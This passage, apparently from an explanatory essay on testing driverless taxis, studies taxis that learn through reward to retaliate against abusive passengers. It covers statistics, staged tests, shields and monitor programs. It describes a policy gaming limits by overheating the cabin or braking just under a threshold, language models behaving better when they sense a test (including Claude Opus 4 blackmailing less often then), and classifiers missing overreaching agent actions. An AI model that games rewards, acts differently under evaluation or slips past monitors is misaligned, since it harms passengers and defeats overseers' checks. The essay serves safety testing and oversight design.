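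The question about deaths remains open. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that a motorcyclist died in September 2025 after running into the back of a Waymo taxi and falling into the path of another car. The taxi may well have done nothing wrong, but RAND's figure of 275 million miles applies only if there are no deaths at all. Even if this were the only death, the upper bound on the death rate after 271 million miles would be about 1.7 per 100 million miles, still above the human rate that RAND used. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to analyse deaths separately.

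The record is much less informative about learned retaliation, of which Waymo's taxis have shown no sign. The first difficulty is that NHTSA, whose reporting order supplies the data, defines a crash as a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property. On a plain reading, a passenger who hurts her neck against the seat belt during a sharp stop has not been in a crash, so her injury would not appear in the data. If a motorcyclist swerved to avoid the stopping taxi and hit a parked van, Waymo would have to report the crash, but it excludes crashes that involve no contact with its own vehicle from the comparison with human drivers.

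A retaliating taxi would do much of its visible damage through rear-end collisions, which would appear in the crash data. Waymo had 88 front-to-rear crashes with an injury, 48% fewer than the human benchmark, compared with 96% fewer at intersections. The smaller improvement could have an innocent explanation, since a careful driver can't do much about an inattentive one behind. But to check for retaliation, an analyst would need to know what the passenger was doing just before each of those 88 crashes, and the public data do not include that.

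Totals can also hide a small pattern of harm. By Waymo's figures, human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over this distance, while Waymo had about 180. If retaliation had caused 50 more such crashes, Waymo could still have reported 77% fewer than human drivers. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, says aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations that plays down unusual cases. That seems a little harsh on data this detailed, but a fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still endanger a particular group of passengers.

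The 271 million miles were driven by many versions of the software. Waymo says that separating them by version would weaken the statistics, and that it judges each new release through a separate safety process. The public record therefore can't show how the version now on the road responds to an abusive passenger.

### Testing for the braking instead of the injury

The company can avoid most of this wait by staging the abuse. Actors can shout at the taxi and kick the seats on a closed track, or engineers can use a loudspeaker and a mechanical leg so that nobody is inside when it brakes. Every test ride then includes abuse, so 6,000 of them can replace 3 million ordinary rides.

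It can save far more by counting sharp brakings, which don't need to hurt anybody to reveal the problem.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Abusive rides needed, with no such event | Ordinary rides needed to encounter that many |
|---|---|---|
| The taxi brakes sharply without a traffic reason on fewer than 1 abusive ride in 20 | 60 | 30,000 |
| The same, on fewer than 1 in 100 | 300 | 150,000 |
| Somebody is injured on fewer than 1 abusive ride in 2,000 | 6,000 | 3 million |

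If a taxi had learned through reward to brake at nearly every abusive passenger, testers posing as such passengers would see this within a few rides. If it had copied human drivers and braked after only 3% of insults, testers would need about 100 rides, with one insult in each, for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The company already knows the chance of abuse on any given ride (1 in 500) and the chance that a sharp stop injures someone (1 in 2,000). Multiplying these by the chance that the taxi responds to abuse by braking sharply gives the risk of an injury from retaliation. If 300 staged rides pass without a sharp stop, the chance of that response is below 1 in 100, so the overall risk is below 1 in 100 million rides. Showing the same thing by carrying passengers and counting injuries would take 300 million rides, or more than 11 years at Waymo's volume.

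The saving depends on the staged abuse resembling what real passengers do, and on the injury rate from the crash research applying to the way this taxi brakes. If the taxi brakes harder than the cars in that research, more people will be hurt each time.

### Paired rides

The clearest evidence of retaliation still comes from pairs of rides that differ only in whether the passenger is abusive. The road, traffic, speed, weather and seat-belt use must all match. On the abusive ride, the passenger starts kicking at a fixed point. Engineers then compare the strongest braking on the two rides in the ten seconds after that point. Braking at about 2 metres per second squared is an ordinary stop, and 7 is close to an emergency stop.

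Testers should look at more than the average. If the taxi brakes at 7 on three abusive rides in a hundred and at 2 on all the others, the average rises only from 2 to 2.15. Testers should also compare each abusive ride with its matching ordinary ride and count the pairs in which only one of the two had a hard stop. Suppose this happens in eight pairs out of 100, and the hard stop is always on the abusive ride. If the abuse made no difference, each of those pairs would be like a coin toss, and the chance of all eight hard stops falling on the abusive ride would be 1 in 256.

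Some of the pairs should include a red light, because a taxi might learn to punish passengers only where it has to stop anyway, by braking harder than it needs to. A test on an empty road would miss that. The engineers should also keep measuring until the passenger has left, in case the response comes late. They should add a third ride in which the passenger sings loudly. If the taxi brakes for the singer too, it is reacting to noise or commotion, which is just as dangerous but probably has a different cause.

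Engineers can make the two rides identical in a simulator, including the random numbers, but small differences in grip and timing remain on a track, so engineers need more pairs of rides there.

The company can make a similar comparison with records from real service, but it has to be more careful. Passengers may be more abusive late at night or in heavy traffic, when taxis brake more anyway. Some passengers shout because the taxi has just braked hard. The analyst therefore has to match rides by road, time and traffic, and check that the abuse came before the braking.

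### Searching for the worst case

The taxi might retaliate only under a combination of conditions that nobody thinks to test, such as two passengers shouting at once in the rain. Engineers can search for such combinations with a program that varies the loudness of the shouting, the timing of the kicks, the speed and the distance to the car behind. The program runs each case in a simulator, keeps the cases with the hardest unexplained braking, makes small changes to them and runs them again. Over thousands of runs, this tends to find much worse behaviour than random testing.

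In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020) suggest challenging developers and their colleagues to create situations in which the system fails. They also suggest imagining the system in a harder setting than the intended one, such as a medieval alley full of tourists instead of a quiet suburb, and then applying any problems this brings to mind to the original setting. For the taxi, the harder setting might be the last ride home after a football final.

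This kind of search cannot show how often the harm occurs, because the 3/n rule requires a random sample of the rides the company cares about, and the search deliberately picks strange ones. If it finds retaliation, the company knows the problem exists but still has to estimate how often the conditions that led to it occur. If 10,000 runs find nothing, that is reassuring only to the extent that the same search finds faults engineers have planted.

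### When the test differs from the street

Simulated passengers do what somebody programmed them to do, or what a model learned from recordings. They may all kick with the same rhythm and give up after the same number of seconds. Marron and colleagues advise engineers to look for parts of a simulation that seem too simple, such as pedestrians who all behave alike, and investigate them further. Actors behave in more varied ways, but they know they are in a test and that nothing they do will get them banned.

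One useful compromise is to feed the policy cabin recordings of real abuse, such as kicks and insults, while a simulator supplies the road. The recording is no use after the taxi brakes, because the recorded passenger can't react to the braking, but by then the engineers have seen the behaviour they were testing for.

A harder problem is that a system may behave differently because it is being tested. Developers and outside evaluators have found that recent language models sometimes write in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test, and that some behave better when they do. Claude Opus 4, for example, blackmailed the fictional executive much less often in runs where it wrote that it was being tested. Nobody knows how often testing changes a model's behaviour, because a model can also respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

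A driving policy can behave differently during a test without understanding what a test is. Suppose the taxi fails the actor test, and the company retrains it on the recordings from the track until it passes. The policy may have learned to brake gently for everyone, or only where there are traffic cones and no shops. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. People wrote that software on purpose, but a learning algorithm could arrive at something similar if the company trains it on recordings of the test.

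The company should therefore keep some tests out of training, run others in ordinary taxis on ordinary streets, and compare the two sets of results. If the taxi never brakes when an actor raises their voice on the track but stops hard after 2% of raised voices in service, the track results are not a reliable guide to how it behaves in service.

### Is learned behaviour unpredictable in principle?

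Some researchers see a deeper obstacle to testing. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people cannot consistently predict the exact actions of a system more intelligent than they are, even if they know its goals. He reasons that anyone who could predict every action could make the same decisions, so the system would not be more intelligent than that person.

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Henry Rice later extended this result to almost any question about what programs compute. So nobody can write an inspection program that correctly determines, for all software, whether it could ever harm a passenger.

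Both arguments are sound within their limits, but neither shows that people can't test a taxi. Yampolskiy's argument is about predicting exactly every action of a system more intelligent than people. An inspector needs to know only whether the taxi brakes hard without a traffic reason. A weak chess player can't predict a strong program's next move but can predict quite confidently that it will win. Turing and Rice showed that no single method works for all programs, but that doesn't rule out establishing how a particular program behaves. A typical driving network does a fixed amount of arithmetic on each observation to produce an action, so engineers can always find out what it does in a given case by running it.

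A digital sensor can produce only a finite number of observations, so testers could in principle run a fixed policy on all of them. In practice there are too many for any computer, however fast. A grey image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, can take 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits.

Events outside the taxi are harder to predict. Marron and colleagues argue that developers will always fail to predict some events, partly because people keep inventing things and partly because several overlooked events can happen together. They still think engineers can prepare a system for these events with general rules, such as slowing down when it cannot understand what is happening. Such rules are sensible, but they need testing too. Another of their examples is to find shelter when under attack, and a taxi that classified a kick as an attack might respond in a way that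 alarms its passenger.

The argument that a system's behaviour is unpredictable is strongest for a taxi that learns in service. Its future policy will depend on what thousands of passengers do in the meantime, so nobody can test that policy in advance.

If a version stays fixed, the company can make a limited claim about it that an official can check. For example, it might claim with 95% confidence that version 41 brakes sharply without a traffic reason on fewer than 1 in 100 abusive rides on dry city streets at up to 50 kilometres per hour. The evidence would be 300 staged rides modelled on real cabin recordings. The claim would not cover snow, motorways or kinds of abuse missing from the recordings, and the company would need new evidence to make the same claim about version 42.

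## Setting limits that learning cannot change

A limit written in separate, fixed code still applies after retraining, when the old test results are out of date. But engineers can't write such limits for a driverless taxi until somebody has decided what the taxi may do when a passenger becomes abusive.

### What a taxi may do to an abusive passenger

The taxi could first play a recorded warning. If the kicking continues, it could connect the passenger to a staff member, who can look into the cabin and may notice that the passenger is having a seizure or fighting somebody off. The staff member could then have the taxi stop somewhere safe and end the ride, and the company could later bar the passenger.

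The later steps can harm the passenger more, so they need better evidence. Warning someone who was only singing does little harm, but leaving a drunk passenger beside a fast road at 3 a.m. could kill them. Marron and colleagues suggest giving an autonomous taxi a general responsibility for its passenger's safety, beyond its goals and the traffic rules. They compare this to driving a friend in a foreign city, where a driver who couldn't finish the trip would help the friend find other transport. With an abusive passenger, this responsibility might mean stopping only where there is a pavement and some light, and offering to call another taxi.

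The published rules of American operators cover some of these steps. Waymo forbids weapons, smoking, alcohol, drugs and touching the driving controls. It decides for itself how much to charge for damage, and it can suspend or bar a rider without notice. Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Rules* require passengers to treat the car and its support staff "in a reasonable manner consistent with public safety and decorum" and set similar penalties. Avride's *Terms of Service* also list prohibited conduct.

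According to Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025), staff at the Amazon-owned driverless-taxi company can watch and listen to the cabin live when they need to. The car won't set off until everyone has buckled up, and Zoox may end the ride if a passenger unbuckles and ignores the reminder. Passengers can ask the car to pull over, but it does so only when conditions are safe.

Pulling over is the only one of these measures that involves how the car drives. But some of the rules could make it harder to discover that a car had learned to retaliate. Zoox forbids riders to test the vehicle. Tesla bans equipment that measures how its cars work, and may cut off a customer who posts a video of someone breaking the rules. Both companies have good reason to discourage stunts. Still, a passenger who kicked the seat and then hurt her neck in a sharp stop might decide not to complain, and a company that learned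 about hard stops mainly from complaints would underestimate the problem.

Operators have also called the police. In July 2026, Waymo disabled a taxi in which two 15-year-olds were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns, according to Neuman's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026). The car waited in a car park until officers came, Police1 reports in *Waymo calls cops on passengers, delivers them to Calif. police* (2026). In September, Waymo alerted San Francisco police to two juveniles handling a rifle in one of its cars. Officers stopped the car and found that the rifle was loaded, but Tom's Hardware could not establish whether Waymo already knew this (*Waymo robotaxi calls cops on riders handling loaded AR-style ghost gun*).

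Calling the police also counts as retaliation, though of a kind that people chose and can defend. It could be much more dangerous than sharp braking, because armed officers who expect a rifle may shoot someone holding a toy. A person should therefore look at the footage before anyone calls the police.

### When stopping is the wrong response

Stopping can leave a self-driving taxi's passengers in danger, even though it seems the safest thing the car can do. Griffith's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* describes an attack on a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two other passengers in San Francisco in January 2026. A man crossed in front of the car, turned back and began punching the windows. He tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill the passengers for giving money to a robot.

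Waymo's cars stop when a person is close by, so this one stayed where it was. The passengers called the police and Waymo's support line. Waymo's staff said they would not direct the car away while someone stood near it, and that the passengers would be all right with the doors locked. Nobody inside could take over the driving. After about six minutes, bystanders began cheering the man on, which distracted him, and he moved far enough from the car for it to drive off.

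Waymo called the attack rare and pointed out that its staff had stayed on the phone throughout. But Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that two vandals attacked another Waymo that May while Sherman Watson sat in the front passenger seat. For about ten minutes he could not sound the horn or get staff to move the car, as the attackers shattered the windscreen in front of him.

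Some passengers still prefer a car that stays still. Five men on electric bikes surrounded Anders Sorman-Nilsson's Waymo in Los Angeles, banged on the windows and told him to open up. They left after about five minutes. He told Griffith that he had felt safe, and that a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. In November 2026 Waymo was advertising its cars to women as a safer way to travel (Chemello, 2026, *Waymo's Latest Play To Win Over Humans To Driverless Taxis*). People who worry about being alone with a driver they don't know may reasonably accept a small risk of being stuck in a stationary car.

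When someone attacks a driverless car, there are options between staying put and driving at the attacker. Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) lists recordings that a remote operator can play outside the car, including "Keep away from the vehicle. You're being recorded" and a warning that the car is about to move. Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* quotes Waymo as saying that riders can reach the emergency services through its app, which also alerts Waymo's staff. A company could also replace "stop if anyone is close" with a narrower rule, such as "do not move towards anyone", so that the car could creep forward while an attacker stood at a side window.

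The narrower rule carries a serious danger, because the attacker might be holding on to the car. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi followed its standard response of pulling over and dragged her about 20 feet. A company that lets its cars move away from attackers needs a reliable way to check that nobody is touching or under the car, and probably a person to approve the move.

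### A chatbot that can end a conversation

In *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025), Anthropic announced that these models could close a chat in its consumer apps if a user was persistently abusive or kept asking for seriously harmful content. Anthropic said it did this mainly as a precaution, because it was unsure whether such models have any welfare to protect and the measure was easy to take.

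Anthropic says Claude should end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. Claude should not do so when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Once a chat ends, the user can't send more messages in it but can start another immediately or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

Claude's judgement about when to end a chat comes from its training and instructions, so it can be wrong. But the app's ordinary code determines what ending a chat does, so Claude can't use this function to delete the user's account or lock the user out for a month. A taxi company could do the same by letting a learned program judge whether a passenger is abusive while fixed code determines what happens next.

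The main difference is that a ride ended by mistake may leave the passenger miles from home, while a chat user would lose only a minute. The taxi therefore needs more checks than Claude does, and an exception for passengers in danger matters even more.

### How people judge a robot that fights back

*The Morality of Abusing a Robot* (2020), by Christoph Bartneck and Merel Keijsers, suggests that the public would not sympathise with a taxi that braked at someone who was kicking it. Participants watched 16 video clips in which people mistreated either a human or a robot, with the same actions and various levels of violence. The participants rated how morally acceptable, violent and abusive each action was, and how much the person intended to do harm.

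Bartneck and Keijsers found no significant difference between participants' moral ratings of abusing a human and abusing a robot. But when the victims fought back, participants judged the robot's response more immoral than the human's. Mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how far one judgement accounts for another, indicated that the difference arose mainly because participants saw the robot's response as more abusive.

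The finding comes from ratings of short films, and a taxi braking hard looks very different from a robot hitting someone. A passenger might not realise that the taxi braked because of the kicking. Still, the finding gives a company another reason not to rely on "the passenger started it" as a defence. It also suggests that people may object to a machine retaliating even if they disapprove just as strongly of the abuse.

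### How a shield works

A shield is a fixed component that checks the taxi's actions before they are carried out and blocks or replaces any that break a rule. Suppose the company lets the taxi brake harder than 3 metres per second squared only for a traffic reason. The taxi is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) when a passenger kicks the seat.

1. The policy proposes braking at 7.
2. The shield measures the distance d to the nearest object in the taxi's path and calculates the braking needed to stop in time, which is v²/2d. If the nearest object is 100 metres ahead, that is 225/200, or about 1.1.
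3. Braking at 7 is far more than the road requires, so it breaks the rule.
4. The shield replaces it with a safe action, such as holding a steady speed and connecting the passenger to support staff.

If a child were standing 16 metres ahead, the taxi would need to brake at 225/32, or about 7 metres per second squared. The shield would let the same proposal through, whatever the passenger was doing. A real shield would also allow for moving objects and the time the brakes take to respond, and would repeat the check many times a second.

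Training must not be able to alter any part of the shield. If the shield gets its distances from a neural network that the company retrains along with the policy, an update could change what the shield counts as an obstacle. The shield should use its own sensors, or a perception program that the company freezes and approves separately. A taxi that can modify its own software must not be able to write to the shield's files.

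Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018) worked out the general method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. Engineers write the safety rule in a formal language and supply a simplified model of how the surroundings can behave. A program then treats the surroundings as an opponent in a game and calculates which actions always leave the system a way to keep obeying the rule. Checking only for immediate harm would miss actions that make later harm unavoidable. In one of the paper's examples, a water tank must never overflow or run dry, but the valve can't switch again for a few seconds after each change, so the shield has to close it while there is still room for more water.

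A shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or inspect the learner's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. In one experiment, a simulated car learned to drive round a block without hitting the walls. With a shield it never crashed, even during training, and it learned faster than an unshielded car. The shield guarantees safety only if the model of the surroundings is accurate, and a block with four walls is much easier to model accurately than a city.

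Training with a shield requires a decision about what the algorithm should learn from a blocked action. In the worked example, pulling over and calling support earns −1. Suppose the policy proposes sharp braking, the shield makes the taxi pull over and call support instead, and the algorithm assigns the resulting −1 to braking. Its estimate for braking then settles at −1, the same as for calling support, so training does not discourage the policy from proposing braking. If someone later switched the shield off to fix a fault, the taxi might well brake sharply the next time a passenger kicked.

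The company could instead subtract 5 points whenever the shield intervenes. The estimate for braking would then fall to −6, and the policy would learn to propose something else. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues found in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that such a penalty improved training in simulated tests with a pendulum and a small drone. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that even with a penalty, the finished policy is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

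A shield also produces useful evidence. If its log shows that the policy proposed sharp braking on 70 of yesterday's 80 abusive rides, the company has found the retaliation before anyone got hurt. The company should keep the log even when the shield blocks every attempt, because those attempts show that the reward needs correcting.

Krasowski, Wang and Althoff (2020) applied the method to more realistic driving, training a program to change lanes using recordings of real motorway traffic. Their safety layer calculated everywhere the surrounding vehicles could be over the next few moments, and permitted only manoeuvres that stayed clear of those areas. When no safe manoeuvre existed, a separate controller, which the researchers had verified, took over. The trained programs caused no collisions during training or testing, which is encouraging, though vehicles in a recording can't react to a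 car that cuts in front of them.

Carmakers are adopting related designs. At the CES trade show in January 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a Mercedes-Benz with two driving systems. A learned model drives when an evaluator judges that it can handle the situation, and a more conventional system takes over when it can't. This design switches between systems more than it checks each action, but it is also meant to limit what the learned model can do alone.

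### What the taxi does when it can't brake

Suppose the shield now blocks every sharp braking that has no traffic reason. The taxi can still drive on, which earns −2, or call support, which earns −1. But it also controls the heating. If it overheats the cabin, some passengers stop kicking to open a window or take off a coat:

10 (fare) − 6 (damage) − 2 (complaints) = 2

Overheating earns less than sharp braking did but more than the other two actions, so the learning algorithm replaces one harm with another. The new harm could be worse in some ways, because heat can endanger a baby or an elderly passenger, and a log of hard stops would no longer show anything wrong.

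The company could forbid temperatures above 24 degrees. The taxi might then learn to brake repeatedly at 2.9, just under the limit. If that leads to 8 points of damage and 1 point of complaints, the taxi earns 1. If the company bans that as well, the taxi might start playing a loud alarm. With 10 points of damage and 0.5 points of complaints, the alarm earns −0.5, which is still more than the −1 for calling support. A list of forbidden actions therefore works only if the company thinks of everything that earns more than −1.

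A list of permitted actions, unlike a list of forbidden ones, also blocks actions the company never thought of. If the shield allows the taxi only to drive on or call support when a passenger is abusive, the taxi learns to call support, because −1 is better than −2. The shield keeps the taxi from using the heating or the alarm even if the company never considered either.

The reward can still lead the taxi to choose the wrong permitted action. If slow support staff raised the penalty for lost time from 9 to 10.5, the reward for calling support would be −2.5, and the taxi would learn to drive on while the passenger kicked. This would be poor service, but the company has already accepted it as tolerable. The company could also have fixed code, rather than the learned policy, call support after, say, ten seconds of kicking.

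A list of permitted actions works only if it covers everything the taxi controls. "Driving on" has to mean driving within set limits on braking, acceleration, steering and speed, with the cabin at a normal temperature and the doors working as usual. Otherwise the taxi could swerve and still count as "driving on". Even the route needs a limit, since a taxi could learn to take abusive passengers over speed bumps.

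Lists of permitted actions also exclude helpful actions that nobody thought of. If smoke fills the cabin, the taxi should open its windows, but it can't if the list doesn't mention windows. Nobody could write a complete list of acceptable manoeuvres for city traffic either. A company could sensibly use a list of permitted actions for responses to passengers, where a handful is enough, and a list of forbidden actions for driving in general. For conduct too varied for either list, it may need programs that judge by learned criteria, but those are harder to inspect.

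The company can rely less on the shield by withholding the cabin microphone and camera from the driving policy. A separate program would use those signals to warn passengers and call staff. The shield would still be useful, because the policy might detect some abuse through the motion sensors it uses for driving, which a hard kick can shake.

### A formula for keeping a safe distance

The best-known set of fixed rules for driverless cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted rules that were precise enough for a computer to check and that would ensure a driverless car following them was never to blame for a collision.

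One rule sets the minimum distance to the car ahead:

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/2b − w²/2B

Here v is the speed of the rear car, w is the speed of the front car, and t is how long the rear car takes to start braking. The formula uses the worst case for that time, in which the rear car accelerates at rate a throughout. The rear car then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

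Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second. The response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 metres per second squared, and the braking rates are 4 for the rear car and 8 for the front car.

- During the response time, the rear car travels 15 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 7.75 metres and reaches 16 metres per second.
- It then needs 16²/(2 × 4) = 32 metres to stop.
- The front car stops in 15²/(2 × 8) = about 14.06 metres.

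The minimum distance is 7.75 + 32 − 14.06, or about 25.7 metres. The rear car would take about 1.7 seconds to cover that distance.

The distance depends heavily on the braking rates the engineers assume. If a wet road reduces the rear car's braking from 4 to 3, the distance rises to about 36.4 metres. If the engineers assume that the car in front will never brake harder than 4, the original distance falls to about 11.6 metres. An inspector should therefore ask for the numbers a company uses as well as the formula. A taxi can obey the rule and still hit the car in front if that car brakes harder than the engineers assumed.

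RSS also has rules on reckless cutting in, right of way, places with poor visibility, and collisions that a car could avoid without causing another. They all concern other road users, so they do little for passengers. Suppose the taxi brakes at 7 m/s² because someone is kicking the seat. The formula allows for a front car braking at up to 8 m/s², so the taxi has complied. If a motorcyclist is only 15 metres behind, the motorcyclist is at fault under the distance rule.

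The rule on avoidable collisions might give the motorcyclist some protection, depending on how the engineers interpret it. But on an empty road, even that rule does not protect a passenger who hits the seat in front. RSS has no term for the force on a passenger's neck or the temperature in the cabin, so an official can learn almost nothing about how well passengers are protected from a claim that a taxi "complies with RSS". A company that wants to protect them has to add its own limits, such as the one on braking without a traffic reason.

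### What limits can cost

A shield can only act on what its sensors detect and its software recognises. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its taxis over how they handled closed motorway lanes and junctions where a person directs the traffic. California had already banned Waymo's taxis from its motorways after a series of incidents. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, by Hogan, describes a taxi that tried to pass a rolling road block, in which a police car weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. A shield that checked only distances might have allowed the taxi to overtake the police car if there was enough room.

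Rules also conflict. The passengers in the January attack needed the car to leave, but the rule protecting people near the car kept it there. Traffic laws can also clash with safety. Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023), in *Self-driving but guided by people*, surveyed more than 2,000 people and held two workshops about a self-driving bus. Workshop participants strongly suggested that self-driving vehicles should always obey the rules of the road. But survey respondents, asked to choose between breaking a rule and causing a collision with injuries, preferred to minimise the harm.

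The researchers think some of the differences may reflect how participants understood the scenarios. People may well support strict rules in general but make exceptions when they imagine somebody getting hurt. Either way, engineers have to decide which rule takes priority, because the shield will do something when two rules clash. The company should write that decision down so that a regulator can object before the situation arises.

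A shield that is too strict can cause more harm than it prevents. If one ride in 500 is abusive, as before, a fleet that makes 40,000 trips a day and retaliates by braking sharply would do so to about 80 passengers a day and injure someone about every 25 days.

The same fleet makes about 800 hard stops a day for real traffic. If the shield wrongly blocks one in 10,000 of these, it will prevent a necessary stop about every 12 or 13 days. Some of the blocked stops could end in a collision that kills a pedestrian, which is far worse than most seat belt injuries.

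The shield should therefore allow hard braking when it can't determine whether there is an obstacle. Suppose this reduces wrongly blocked stops to one in a million, or about one every three and a half years. The shield would then also let through a tenth of the retaliatory brakings, so retaliation would injure somebody about every 250 days. This is a much better result, but it may not last, because the brakings that get through still earn 4.5 points. The policy could learn to brake at passengers mainly where the shield is uncertain, such as beside parked cars. The company should track the share of retaliatory brakings that get through in each version, and correct the reward as well.

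Being too cautious can also endanger people outside the car. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo taxis stopped because they couldn't cope with junctions whose traffic lights had failed, and they contributed to gridlock during an emergency. On 4 July 2026, Waymo taxis stood still in traffic lanes after the city's fireworks. Barmann reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie blamed them for "ultimately bringing traffic to a standstill", although the streets were already congested. Uber also blamed Waymo, but the two companies compete in the city.

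Each of those taxis may have been right to stop, given what its sensors could detect. As with the honking taxis, the trouble came from many cars following the same rule at once. Before a company adds a rule that makes its taxis stop, it should simulate the whole fleet in a power cut or a crowd, and measure how long ambulances would take to get through.

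## Using one program to oversee another

A fixed limit can stop a driverless taxi from braking sharply at a passenger, but nobody can write a limit for every unpleasant thing a taxi might learn to do. It might take abusive passengers the long way round, or let them out on the wrong side of a busy road. To catch such behaviour, the company needs a program that examines what the taxi did and whether the circumstances justified it. Etzioni and Etzioni called for programs of this kind, which they called AI Guardians. They wanted to divide AI into operational programs, which drive cars or grant loans, and oversight programs, which check the operational ones and keep them within the law.

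### Five kinds of guardian

*Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* describes guardians with five different jobs. Applied to the taxi, they would work roughly like this.

| Guardian | Its job | What it would do about the taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Interrogator | Find out why a system acted as it did | After an injury, rerun the trip in a simulator with and without the kicking |
| Auditor | Review many past decisions | Compare hard stops on abusive and quiet rides across the fleet |
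| Monitor | Ride along and check conduct as it happens | Flag a sharp stop on an empty road within seconds |
| Enforcer | Act when someone ignores a warning | Alert the company, then the licensing authority, or suspend the taxi's permit |
| Ethics bot | Work out a person's moral preferences and pass them to that person's machines | Ask the taxi to keep to the slower lanes when children are aboard |

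The monitor and the auditor would do the most to reveal retaliation. A monitor could flag the first sharp stop on the first night, but one unexplained stop may be a sensor fault. An auditor works more slowly, but it can show that the stops cluster on rides where somebody was kicking the seats.

The ethics bot would help least. It serves the user rather than the manufacturer or the government, and it infers the user's values from records of what the user has done, such as purchases and donations. But a taxi shouldn't throw passengers against their seat belts, whatever their values are. The bot may also misjudge those values, because what people usually do may differ from what they think is right. The Etzionis had noticed the same weakness in cars that learn from crowds.

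### Why people can't keep up

The Etzionis argue that no human could follow a learning system's changes as they happen, let alone decide whether each one is legal. A guardian program would keep checking the speed limit without fatigue, even in an empty car. They also expect guardian programs to need only a tiny fraction of the time and money that human inspectors would.

The numbers support them. If the company's 2,000 taxis make 40,000 trips a day and each trip lasts 15 minutes, they produce 10,000 hours of cabin video daily. Watching all of it would take 1,250 people on eight-hour shifts.

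People also get worse at this kind of work the longer they do it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with Claude Code, a tool in which a Claude model writes and runs software on the user's computer. The tool can ask the user to approve each risky command, or it can leave the decision to a classifier, a second model that blocks commands it rates as dangerous. A research firm paid 1,053 testers to do coding tasks and, partway through, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

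The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Still, these limitations are unlikely to explain the whole of such a large gap. Anthropic also reports that real users reject only 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval. This suggests that a taxi company would probably get more from its staff by asking them to decide a few substantial questions a day than by showing them hundreds of clips.

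### Can the overseer be simpler than the taxi?

*Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* argues that a guardian does not need to be more intelligent than the system it oversees. A household circuit breaker is far less sophisticated than the wiring and appliances it protects, yet it is reliable, and a person can trip it in an emergency.

This argument is good when the violation is easy to measure. A circuit breaker responds only to current. A speed monitor needs the taxi's speed and a map of the limits, and doesn't need the ability to drive. Sharp braking at passengers is nearly as easy to detect, with one sensor for deceleration and another for the distance to whatever is ahead.

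The argument weakens when judging an act takes as much understanding as choosing it. Suppose the taxi lets an abusive passenger out 300 metres short of her destination. This may be retaliation, or the road may be closed. To tell which, an overseer has to know whether there are roadworks, where else the taxi could have stopped, and whether it would have dropped a polite passenger at the same spot. The taxi needed almost all of this information to choose the stop. A simple overseer that flagged every drop-off more than 50 metres from the destination would constantly flag harmless stops.

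*How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, it had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might accept a request to tidy up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

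Results are much worse on harder cases. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test in which testers deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The classifier let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked, or 81%, and blocked about 20% of the legitimate ones. BestHub's account is second-hand, and ordinary work contains far fewer such cases, so the 81% doesn't refute the 17%. But a catch rate depends on the test cases as well as the monitor, so an official who hears that a taxi company's monitor catches 95% of retaliation should ask to see the cases it was tested on.

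Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, rejects the idea of a simple overseer for advanced AI. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes him as saying that a guardrail AI must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors. Etzioni and Etzioni nearly agree in *Keeping AI Legal*. They expect that guardians will have to become smarter as operational programs improve, which is hard to reconcile with an overseer as simple as the circuit breaker.

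Each position seems right for different violations. The taxi company could use a simple monitor for braking, speed and cabin temperature, and a more capable one for routes and drop-offs. The company should trust the capable one less, because there is no single measurement to check its verdicts against.

### Why most alarms are false

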